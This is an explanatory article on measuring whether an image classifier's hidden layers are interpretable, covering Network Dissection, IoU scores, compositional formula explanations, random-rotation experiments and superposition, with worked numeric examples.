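# Measuring Whether the Hidden Layers of an Image Classifier Become More Interpretable

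## What is measured when a layer is called interpretable

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category for it, such as "ski resort" or "airliner". Many of the best-studied classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from those in the previous layer. The network takes in pixel colours and produces one score per category. The numbers in between, in the hidden layers, get their meaning from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until the categories are mostly right, without an engineer specifying what any hidden layer should represent.

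Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's hidden layers represent. Some researchers also retrain, widen, prune or regularise a network and then report that its hidden layers have become easier to understand. Such a claim needs a metric to support it, and the field has not agreed on one. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single metric meets every reasonable requirement. It also notes that existing software toolkits mostly evaluate heatmaps, which mark the pixels behind one prediction, and lack a common framework for explanations in terms of concepts.

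### From an image to a layer

A convolutional layer consists of learned filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum at every position and, in most designs, sets negative results to zero. The resulting grid of values is an activation map. A filter and its map make up one channel, which most of this literature calls a unit (or "neuron"). The next layer's filters slide over the whole stack of maps, so values deeper in the network depend on larger patches of the image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a typical network with 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 channels.

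A layer with three channels is enough to illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose each of its maps has four positions, and the photograph shows a dog, a bicycle wheel and a window with the sun glinting in it. The numbers below are invented.

| Position | What is there | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Glint in a window | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Upper right | Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
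| Lower left | Dog | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower right | Dog in front of wheel | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is one channel's activation map. Each row is a vector of three numbers, the layer's representation of that position. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) averages each map over its positions to get one vector for the whole image, here (1, 1, 0.75).

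A direction assigns one weight to each channel, and its value at a position is the weighted sum of the activations there. The direction (½, ½, 0) gives 0.5 at both upper positions and 1.5 at both lower ones, so it is high exactly where there is a dog. The direction (½, −½, 0) is high exactly where there is a wheel. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on everything else, and the three units together form the layer's natural basis, the axes in which the network does its arithmetic. The dog direction, the wheel direction and channel 3 form another basis for the same layer. Switching to it loses no information, because the original activations can be computed from the new values. When a layer stores more features than it has units, which is called superposition, no basis with only as many axes as units can give every feature its own axis.

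### Three properties with one name

In the invented layer, a trained classifier can find the dog without error. It takes the dot product of the layer's activations with the direction (½, ½, 0) and outputs "dog" whenever the result exceeds 1. Such a classifier, trained on a frozen layer, is called a linear probe. It tests readability, meaning whether a simple rule can extract the concept from the layer. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, lists what people take good probe performance to indicate, which is the quality of the representation or the readability or extractability of the information in it, but none of these describes an individual unit.

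No single unit in the example matches the dog's location exactly. Channel 1 is active (above zero) at the dog, at the wheel and where they overlap. The usual score for such a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where either holds. For channel 1, that is two positions out of three, or 0.67, for both "dog" and "wheel". Channel 2 scores no higher at any cutoff. The layer therefore has perfect readability for both concepts but poor concept alignment. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) defines interpretability as the degree of alignment with concepts people can interpret. Its procedure, Network Dissection, matches single units to labelled concepts.

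Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the general form of this gap. They take data with known underlying factors, train a probe to recover the factors, and record how much each unit contributes to predicting each factor. For unit *i* and *K* factors, the disentanglement score is

D_i = 1 − H(P_i),

where P_i is the unit's importance for the different factors, scaled to sum to one, and H is its entropy with logarithms to base *K*. A unit that matters for one factor only gets 1. In the invented layer the dog probe and the wheel probe both lean equally on channels 1 and 2, so each of those channels has P = (½, ½), an entropy of 1 and a score of 0. A linearly mixed copy of the factors, as Eastwood and colleagues point out, lets a linear probe recover everything and still earns the worst possible disentanglement.

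Conversely, if one unit closely tracks "dog", a probe can read "dog" from the layer by putting all its weight on that unit.

Understandability depends on whether a person who has looked at images that excite a unit can tell what else will excite it, or can describe its subject in words. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) treat it as visual coherence. A basis is more interpretable if people can recognise the common pattern in the images that most activate its elements, and can find that pattern in new images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a person can point to where a feature will be active in a new picture and whether the person can describe what it represents, since a feature may be easy to locate and hard to name, or the reverse.

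A channel can be understandable without aligning with any labelled concept. Most people who saw a dozen of channel 3's strongest images would quickly see that it responds to glints. But if the labelled images contain dogs and wheels and no label for glints, the channel matches nothing and counts as uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues concede that a unit will score badly if it matches something understandable that is missing from their own label set, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts.

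Channel 1 has the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and channel 1 easily qualifies as a "dog" detector, even though its strongest images would be a mix of dogs and wheels. A detector label is therefore weaker evidence that a unit is understandable than it sounds. The low threshold is still more reasonable than it looks. The best airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 had an IoU of only 0.09, yet a simple cutoff on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a different dataset.

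In their 2026 paper, Colin and colleagues criticize Network Dissection for conflating alignment with interpretability. The criticism seems logically sound, but their data test it only indirectly, because they measure a model's overall agreement with human perception rather than the match between one unit and one label. They compare six vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches) and ask whether this overall agreement predicts how well people understand a model's features. Agreement on broad categories partly predicted understanding, but agreement on fine visual detail did not.

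### What every measure has to specify

The measures share a common structure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) rewrites 19 existing methods for checking a unit's description in the same mathematical form. One list of numbers records how active the unit is on each image or pixel, a second records how far the concept is present there, and the score is a function of the two lists. This framework grades one description of one unit. A claim about a whole layer requires four parts: a choice of units, the two lists for each unit, a function that scores them, and a way of combining the scores across units.

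The first step is to choose which units to measure. They may be all the channels of a layer, a sample of them, or directions found by an algorithm. Oikarinen and colleagues allow a unit to be any function that turns an input into a single number. This is reasonable, but it means that two papers can both report on "the layer" and have measured different objects in it.

Measures also differ in the source of their concepts and in the probing dataset, the images on which researchers run the measure. Zhou and colleagues use images that people have labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues instead use a segmentation model to mark 1,825 concepts, so any mistakes it makes affect the score. Many tests with people use no list of concepts, and participants have to find the pattern themselves.

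The score for one unit comes third, and the formula can change which label the unit gets. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with a dataset of six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only on pets.

| Candidate label | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of concept images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
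| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share does not distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and the second gives the maximum score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others. Researchers compute the first share when they show people a unit's strongest images and ask whether a description fits. IoU also depends on the threshold for counting a unit as active. Zhou and colleagues use the top 0.5% of its values and Bau and colleagues the top 1%, so their IoU values are not directly comparable, although both call the method network dissection.

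The last step is to combine the unit scores into one number for the layer. Zhou and colleagues count unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, Bau and colleagues found matches for 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several of these concepts were matched by more than one unit, so counting matched units would give a different figure, as would dividing by the size of the layer. The choice of measure can change how networks rank. When Zhou and colleagues compared five architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, while VGG had the most per unit. They preferred the raw count because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. This preference is defensible, but the raw count favours wide layers.

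### Two networks, one higher score

Suppose two networks, A and B, differ by one change in training, and B scores higher when the same measure is applied to the same layer of both. The change may have made that layer more interpretable, but several other things could have raised the score.

The new training might change only how concepts align with channels. Suppose it moves "dog" onto channel 1 and "wheel" onto channel 2 in the invented layer, without changing the information the layer contains. The best IoU for each concept rises from 0.67 to 1, while probe accuracy remains perfect. A report based on IoU would then show an improvement that a report based on probe accuracy would not, and both would be correct.

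Something like the reverse may have happened when Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, to AlexNet, an early CNN. Accuracy barely changed (50.5% against 50.0%), but the unit matches fell markedly. They suggest, as an intuition, that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes away from the concepts. The drop in matches alone does not establish this.

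A layer's size may also affect its score, because a wider layer has more units that could be counted as matches and gives a probe more weights to fit. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on images with seven known factors. Increasing the layer from 10 to 500 units hardly changed how much a probe could recover about the factors at its best (0.99 against 1.0). But their score for how easily a probe could recover them rose from 0.72 to 0.93, which they attributed to simple probes starting out better when they have more parameters.

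The vocabulary can bias a comparison between two networks. Zhou and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained on photographs of places than in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection centred on single objects. They attribute the difference to the many objects in a scene. This is plausible, but many of Broden's labels come from ADE, which is also a collection of scenes, so part of the gap could arise because the labels better cover the features of networks trained on places.

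Chance could also explain a difference in measured interpretability, and it is easy to overlook. Training starts from random weights, and many studies test only a sample of units. For ResNet50, the 2024 experiments by Colin and colleagues used 80 units from 43 layers, an average of fewer than two per layer. That may be enough to support a claim about the whole network, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about a particular layer.

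The score people would get with no understanding of a unit may also differ between networks. An earlier study asked people which of two images activates a unit more strongly, and they were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a transformer. In 2026 Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the informative example images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should have lowered accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer. Measured from these baselines, the ranking reverses, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

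## Matching single channels to labelled concepts

Tests with people need new participants for every network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by having people label a set of images once. A program then runs the images through any network and compares the labels with each unit's responses. Zhou and colleagues published a longer version that covers more networks and lists the method's weaknesses.

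### The labelled images

The labelled images come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. They also automatically labelled every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
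| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated automatically |

The rows add up to 1,376 rather than the official total of 1,197, presumably because a word that occurs in two categories counts only once in the total. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", discarded 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images.

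One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels always cover the whole image. A unit that responds only to the stove in kitchen photographs therefore overlaps with only a small part of the area labelled "kitchen", no matter how reliably it identifies kitchens.

### From activation map to score

For each unit, the procedure collects its activations at every position of every image and sets a threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with smaller activations.

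An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the program enlarges it to the size of the label masks. It does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. All pixels at or above the threshold then form the unit's mask, M. For a concept with label mask L, the score is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where the bars stand for a number of pixels and both sums run over images. Only images with at least one label from the concept's own category enter the sums. A photograph with texture labels and no object labels gives no information on whether it contains a dog, so it does not affect the score for "dog".

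Suppose a photograph is three pixels wide and three high, and the unit's map has four values at the photograph's corners, with 0 and 4 at the top and 4 and 8 at the bottom. Interpolation gives the following grid, in which a dog covers four pixels.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Centre | 2 | 4 (dog) | 6 |
| Bottom | 4 (dog) | 6 (dog) | 8 (dog) |

With a threshold of 5, the unit is active on three pixels, two of which belong to the dog. The active area and the dog together cover 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 pixels, so this photograph alone would give an IoU of 2/5, or 0.4.

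Suppose a second photograph has a dog covering three pixels, but the unit stays below its threshold, and a third has a car, no dog and two active pixels. Neither adds to the intersection, but they add three and two pixels to the union, so the IoU for "dog" falls to 2/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.2. This is the ratio of the totals across all three photographs, whereas the average of their separate scores would be 0.13. Because the method pools pixels, a dog that fills the frame affects the result more than one in the distance.

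Each unit is labelled with the concept that gives it the highest IoU. Units with an IoU above 0.04 count as detectors, and the layer's score is its number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but it doesn't support absolute claims, such as that a certain percentage of a layer is interpretable.

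### The check against human raters

To test whether the labels make sense to people, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. In an earlier study, people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and written a short phrase for the unit. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters accepted its phrase.

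For each of these units, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and answered whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. Raters saw them in random order and weren't told where each came from.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written phrases endorsed | Network Dissection labels endorsed |
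|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are worst at the first layer, where they trail the human phrases by 45 points. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, since Broden's colours and textures adequately describe only a minority of the units there. The breakdown in Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation and suggests that texture labels also fit poorly at the top of the network. Among the 23 conv5 units with texture labels, raters endorsed 39% of the labels and 96% of the human phrases. For the 114 units with object labels, the figures were 75% and 90%. A claim that retraining produced more object detectors therefore has better human support than the same claim about texture detectors.

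Some disagreements between people and the program are differences in description more than errors. People called one conv4 unit a window detector, while the program matched it to "chequered". People described another unit as "horizontal lines", and the program matched it to "crosswalk".

The check leaves out the units for which people had no accepted phrase, 62 of the 256 in conv5. The 71% therefore measures how often a label is right for units that people can describe, not how often Network Dissection assigns a confident label to a unit that makes no sense to people. Such false detectors would inflate a layer's count. The 71% may also understate the quality of the labels that are counted. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the numbers of units by category add up exactly to the number of interpretable units in each layer, so apparently every interpretable unit had a label in the test, including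 any with an IoU below 0.04.

### Which architectures score highest

Bau and colleagues found that ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. Both groups link the ranking to depth, as ResNet and DenseNet have far more layers than AlexNet.

But those networks also have far wider final layers. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and VGG-16's has 512, while ResNet-152's has 2,048 and DenseNet-161's has 2,208. The two widest layers had the most unique detectors, and the narrowest had the fewest. VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per unit. Neither width nor depth can fully explain the ranking, because GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 and has a wider final layer, yet it has fewer unique detectors.

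The five architectures differ in many ways at once, so the ranking cannot show which difference is responsible for it. Two properties of the score also affect what such a comparison can show.

### A ceiling on IoU

Suppose a unit is active on a share *a* of the scored pixels and a concept covers a share *p*. Their intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

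IoU ≤ min(a, p) / max(a, p).

A unit can get a perfect score only if its active area is the same size as the area the concept covers. Network Dissection fixes the active area at about 0.5% of positions, which limits the score as follows.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 9% | 0.055 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
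| 25% | 0.02 |

With *a* at 0.005, a concept can pass the 0.04 cut-off only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. The upper limit affects colours most. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the dataset, and a unit whose active pixels all had that colour would score at most 0.055. That score would be only about a tenth of the maximum for an object that covers 1% of the pixels. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore describe a nearly flawless colour detector or a poor object detector, and averaging IoU over units with different kinds of labels combines scores that aren't comparable.

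The limit is less strict for some concepts, because the threshold is set on the whole dataset while the score uses only images labelled in the concept's category. If a quarter of the images have part labels and a unit is active only in those, it is active in 2% of their pixels instead of 0.5%. A part could then cover up to half of the scored pixels before a match became impossible. If a unit is mostly active in the other images, the limit on large concepts is stricter. Interpolation also changes the active share a little, because it flattens isolated peaks.

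Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold so that units were active on between 0.25% and 4% of positions. With looser thresholds, more units matched generic concepts such as colours and textures, which the ceiling helps explain. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses at the usual setting, but both matched "brown" at a looser one. They conclude that a tight threshold shows what a unit specifically selects. They are probably right, but part of the shift follows from the areas alone, because the highest possible score for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44 at the 4% setting.

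The ceiling does not by itself favour either of two networks measured with the same procedure, because units in both are active on the same share of the dataset, but it can hide a real change. If retraining gave a network clean detectors for sky or walls, and those concepts each covered more than an eighth of the scored pixels, the count might not change at all. The same group's 2020 study used a looser threshold of 1%, which doubles the size a concept can have before it becomes undetectable.

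### More units, more unique detectors

The number of unique detectors depends on how many units had a chance to match something. Imagine 100 equally likely concepts and a layer in which each unit, independently of the others, has a 20% chance of matching one of them. The chance that a particular unit matches "dog" is 0.2/100, or 0.002. The chance that none of *N* units does so is 0.998 to the power *N*, and the expected number of unique detectors is

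100 × (1 − 0.998^N).

| Units in the layer | Expected matched units | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 102 | 64 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 154 | 78.5 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 410 | 98 | 0.05 |

Tripling the layer from 256 to 768 units nearly doubles the number of unique detectors, though no unit has improved. Dividing by the number of units biases the comparison towards narrow layers instead, because a wide layer detects the common concepts many times over and each repeat adds only to the denominator. So the ratio, in which VGG leads, is no more neutral than the raw count, in which ResNet leads. In this model the share of units that match a concept stays at 20% at any width, but it ignores variety. A 256-unit layer with 51 dog detectors would score the same as one whose 51 detectors cover 40 different concepts.

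Real concepts are not equally common and the units of a layer do not learn independently, so the exact figures would differ in practice. Zhou and colleagues say the count may be biased towards large networks, and Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors after tripling the width of AlexNet's last layer. The effect cancels out when researchers retrain or regularise a network without changing the layer's size. Widening and pruning change that size, so claims about them are the most exposed to the effect.

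### Formulas in place of single labels

A unit can respond to something that no single label covers. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore matched units to logical formulas of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Trying every formula is impractical, so they used beam search, which starts from single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with further concepts through AND, OR and NOT, keeps the best ten again, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen number of concepts. If that number is one, the method is the same as ordinary Network Dissection.

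"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" applies its method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places, using 1,105 concepts. The mean intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and stadiums but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The longer description is better here because the unit responds to sports fields in general.

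The rise in the mean is harder to interpret. A search for formulas of up to ten concepts also includes all the shorter ones, so the best IoU can only stay the same or increase if the search is exhaustive. Improvement is easy, too. Suppose a formula and a unit's active area have an intersection of *I* pixels and a union of *U*, and the next step adds, by OR, a concept that does not overlap the formula. If the new concept covers *i* further active pixels and *e* inactive ones, the IoU becomes (I + i)/(U + e), which is an improvement whenever

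i/e > I/U.

A unit can reach an IoU of 0.05 with a concept when it is active on only one in 20 of the concept's pixels. If the two were unrelated, it would be active on about one in 200, so chance alone will seldom produce a match. A weak association is enough, however, and the search tries more than a thousand concepts.

Longer formulas also make the count of unique detectors useless. With single labels, each label that Mu and Andreas found applied to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units had about 196 different labels. With three concepts per formula, 97% of the formulas occurred only once, and with ten, all of them did. Some units are surely more specialised than single labels suggest, as Mu and Andreas infer from this, but there are so many possible formulas that even two similar units will rarely get exactly the same one. The count would therefore go from about 196 to 512 without any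 change in the network.

The formulas are more convincing as descriptions. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful formulas was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things that all have vertical rails. They also used formulas to predict errors. A unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". Successfully predicting errors is better evidence than a higher IoU, because the search for formulas did not optimise for it.

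Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected that IoU is used both to select the formulas and to evaluate them, and proposed evaluating them by Detection Accuracy instead. This measure takes the images that contain what the formula describes and gives the share in which the unit's active area overlaps it at all. Across four networks, formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8% of units, but a higher Detection Accuracy for between 43% and 61%, depending on the network. In ResNet-18, average Detection Accuracy generally fell as formulas grew longer.

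Detection Accuracy is also biased, because it ignores activity outside the described area. A unit that responds to all animals could therefore get a perfect score for "flamingo". When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the search's best candidates, 438 of ResNet-18's 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the classifier's accuracy. They got better results by using it only to decide when to stop, continuing the search as long as Detection Accuracy improved. Each added concept then had to satisfy a second criterion. This left 245 units with one concept and gave the others formulas of varying length.

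Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm guaranteed to find it within the usual limits on length and form. On Broden, beam search had missed it for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For the units where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, and by even less in the other two networks. Search errors therefore matter much less than the choice of length when comparing scores.

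They matter more for what a formula means. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to test this. The optimal search applied the exclusion only to flowers, which can be tested because the dataset has images of flowers in dining rooms. La Rosa and Gilpin also note that, with no limit on formula length, their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would converge to 1. Any two networks would then look equally interpretable.

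All of these formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) splits a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. In a manual inspection, about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across these ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the top range. Some increase was inevitable, because more formulas per unit give more chances for a mismatch. Even so, a label based on 0.5% of positions is weak evidence of what a unit does the rest of the time.

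### A limited vocabulary and few matched units

Every result so far depends on which concepts someone has labelled. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which this can make a good unit score poorly. The concept may be hard to name, like the corner of a room. It may be more specific than the labels, so that a unit for the legs of wooden stools gets a low IoU with "chair". Or several units may represent the concept jointly, so that no single unit matches it.

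They responded by promising a larger Broden, as Bau and colleagues had in 2017. Formulas help with some of the gaps, as the vertical rails show, but Mu and Andreas concede that formulas also cannot include a feature absent from the annotations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with masks from a segmentation model, so that users can add or remove concepts. This removes the fixed list but makes the score depend on the segmentation model. Both Network Dissection and the formulas still need masks, so they apply mainly to convolutional units, as *CoSy* (2024) points out for the formulas.

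*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) raises the more basic objection that the numbers are too low to justify calling units concept detectors. The best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of about 0.3, and the paper does not justify its cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass that cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match a unit, while as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

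Part of this criticism underestimates the overlap that an IoU score represents. Two equally large areas with an IoU of 0.3, which Freiesleben reads as a 30% match, cover 46% of each other. If the concept takes up 1.5% of the scored pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the maximum IoU is 0.33, so a score of 0.3 is close to the best possible. The unmatched concepts are not much of a problem either. Bau and colleagues suggest that networks develop units for what their task requires, and they found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colourise images, which receives only grey images as input. A scene classifier has no obvious need for a separate unit for each of 1,197 words.

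The complaint about the cut-off is stronger. At an IoU of 0.04, two equally large areas cover less than 8% of each other. If the unit's area and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, this is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the method compares each unit with more than a thousand concepts and keeps the best match. The main evidence that most matches are not accidents is that randomly rotating AlexNet's last layer removed 80% of its unique detectors, although the rotated layer, whose axes have no special meaning, still had a fifth as many as the original.

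Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing it damages the network's use of that concept, which IoU cannot test. He cites follow-up experiments by the same group in which removing units reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He finds this evidence unconvincing. One layer has 37 airplane units, so losing any one of them may indeed matter little. His objection counts against the claim that the network stores "airplane" in a single unit, but less against the weaker claim that Network Dissection was built to support, which is that a unit's activity and a labelled concept tend to occur in the same places.

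## How the choice of axes changes the result

Network Dissection scores a layer one channel at a time, so the result depends on how concepts line up with the channels. Zhou and colleagues measured this dependence by changing a trained layer's axes without changing what the layer encodes.

### The rotation experiment

The researchers started from two hypotheses. The first is that concepts lie along typical directions of a layer, in which case a random mixture of channels should be about as interpretable as a single channel. Earlier work had reported this, so it was the default assumption. The second is that training produces a special set of axes that match concepts, in which case a random change of axes should destroy many of the matches.

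The test used conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the vector of 256 activations at each image position by a random orthogonal matrix Q, whose 256 rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This rotates the activation vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. To make every rotation equally likely, they filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and made its columns perpendicular one by one.

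Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. A channel that detected airplanes therefore contributes only a little to each new unit.

The rotation loses no information. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x and g the rest of the network. The transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so if the rest of the network first multiplies its input by Qᵀ, it computes

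g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

which is the original output for every image. Yet this is the rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a related collection with 365 scene categories. The number fell in both networks, and by more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to lose.

They also tried partial rotations Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. Applying Q^½ twice, for example, has the same effect as applying Q once. The number of unique detectors decreased as α grew, so even a partial rotation of a layer's axes during training could lower its score.

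The algebra assumes that the later layers are given Qᵀ. Without it, they would have to learn from the rotated values, which could be harder. To check this, Zhou and colleagues froze the Places365 network up to pool5 (the pooled output of conv5) and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. The network's original accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining, it was 51.9% with the unrotated values and 51.7% with the rotated ones. This control used a different network and a slightly later stage than the 80% result, but it supports the same conclusion, that two networks can be equally accurate while one has far fewer interpretable units.

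### A rotation by hand

Two channels are enough to show how the matches disappear. Suppose one channel detects wheels perfectly and the other detects dogs. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

unit 1 = (wheel + dog)/√2 and unit 2 = (dog − wheel)/√2.

| What is there | Wheel channel | Dog channel | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
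| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dog in front of wheel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Each original channel has an IoU of 1 with its concept. Multiplying the new units by √2 and then adding 1 to the second gives the first two channels of the invented layer used earlier to introduce the measures. As with those channels, neither new unit has an IoU above 0.67 with either concept.

Suppose a filter in the next layer computes 3 × wheel + 1 × dog. To produce the same output everywhere from the new units, it needs the weights 2.83 and −1.41. For the dog alone, this gives 2.83 × 0.71 − 1.41 × 0.71, which is 1 after rounding, as before.

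A smaller rotation changes the result less. At 20 degrees, the units become 0.94 × wheel + 0.34 × dog and 0.94 × dog − 0.34 × wheel, and with a cut-off of 0.5 they still detect every wheel and dog without error. Real activations are less tidy, so matches already close to the 0.04 threshold would presumably disappear first.

### A real gain or a change of coordinates

Reversing the experiment would resemble the imagined retraining that moved "dog" and "wheel" onto separate channels. Multiplying the rotated layer by Qᵀ would increase the number of unique detectors fivefold without changing any predictions.

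This gain is real for people who inspect units, because they work with the channels they are given when they look at the images that activate a channel most strongly, or switch a channel off to see what the network can no longer do. Someone who received only the rotated network would not know Q and would have to search for the detectors. The choice of channels also affects the network's computation, because most convolutional networks set negative values to zero separately in each channel. A rotation therefore has to be undone before the next such step for the network to compute the same function.

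For anyone who works with directions rather than single channels, rotating the axes only changes the coordinates. A linear probe can reach the same accuracy before and after the rotation if its weights are rotated to match. A higher count of interpretable channels would support the claim that more concepts now have a channel of their own, and is worth reporting in those words, but it would not show that the network had learned to recognise more concepts.

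The experiment compares the natural basis only with random axes, so it doesn't show whether other axes would be better still. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that, in their earlier work on convolutional networks, well-chosen combinations of units captured coherent features better on average than single units did. Training seems to make the natural basis better than random axes, but not the best available.

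### Three features in two channels

Superposition could explain why. Suppose a layer has two channels but stores three features, with a dog adding (1, 0) to the activations, a wheel (0, 1) and a lamp (0.71, 0.71). Channel 1 then responds to dogs and lamps, and channel 2 to wheels and lamps. Both channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Rotating the axes can only change which features share an axis, because two axes are too few to give each of the three features its own.

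This arrangement is useful to a network because each image contains only a few of the many things that could appear in it. If dogs, wheels and lamps rarely occur together, the next layer can usually distinguish them. But the activation (1, 1) is ambiguous, since it could come from a strong lamp signal or from a dog and a wheel together.

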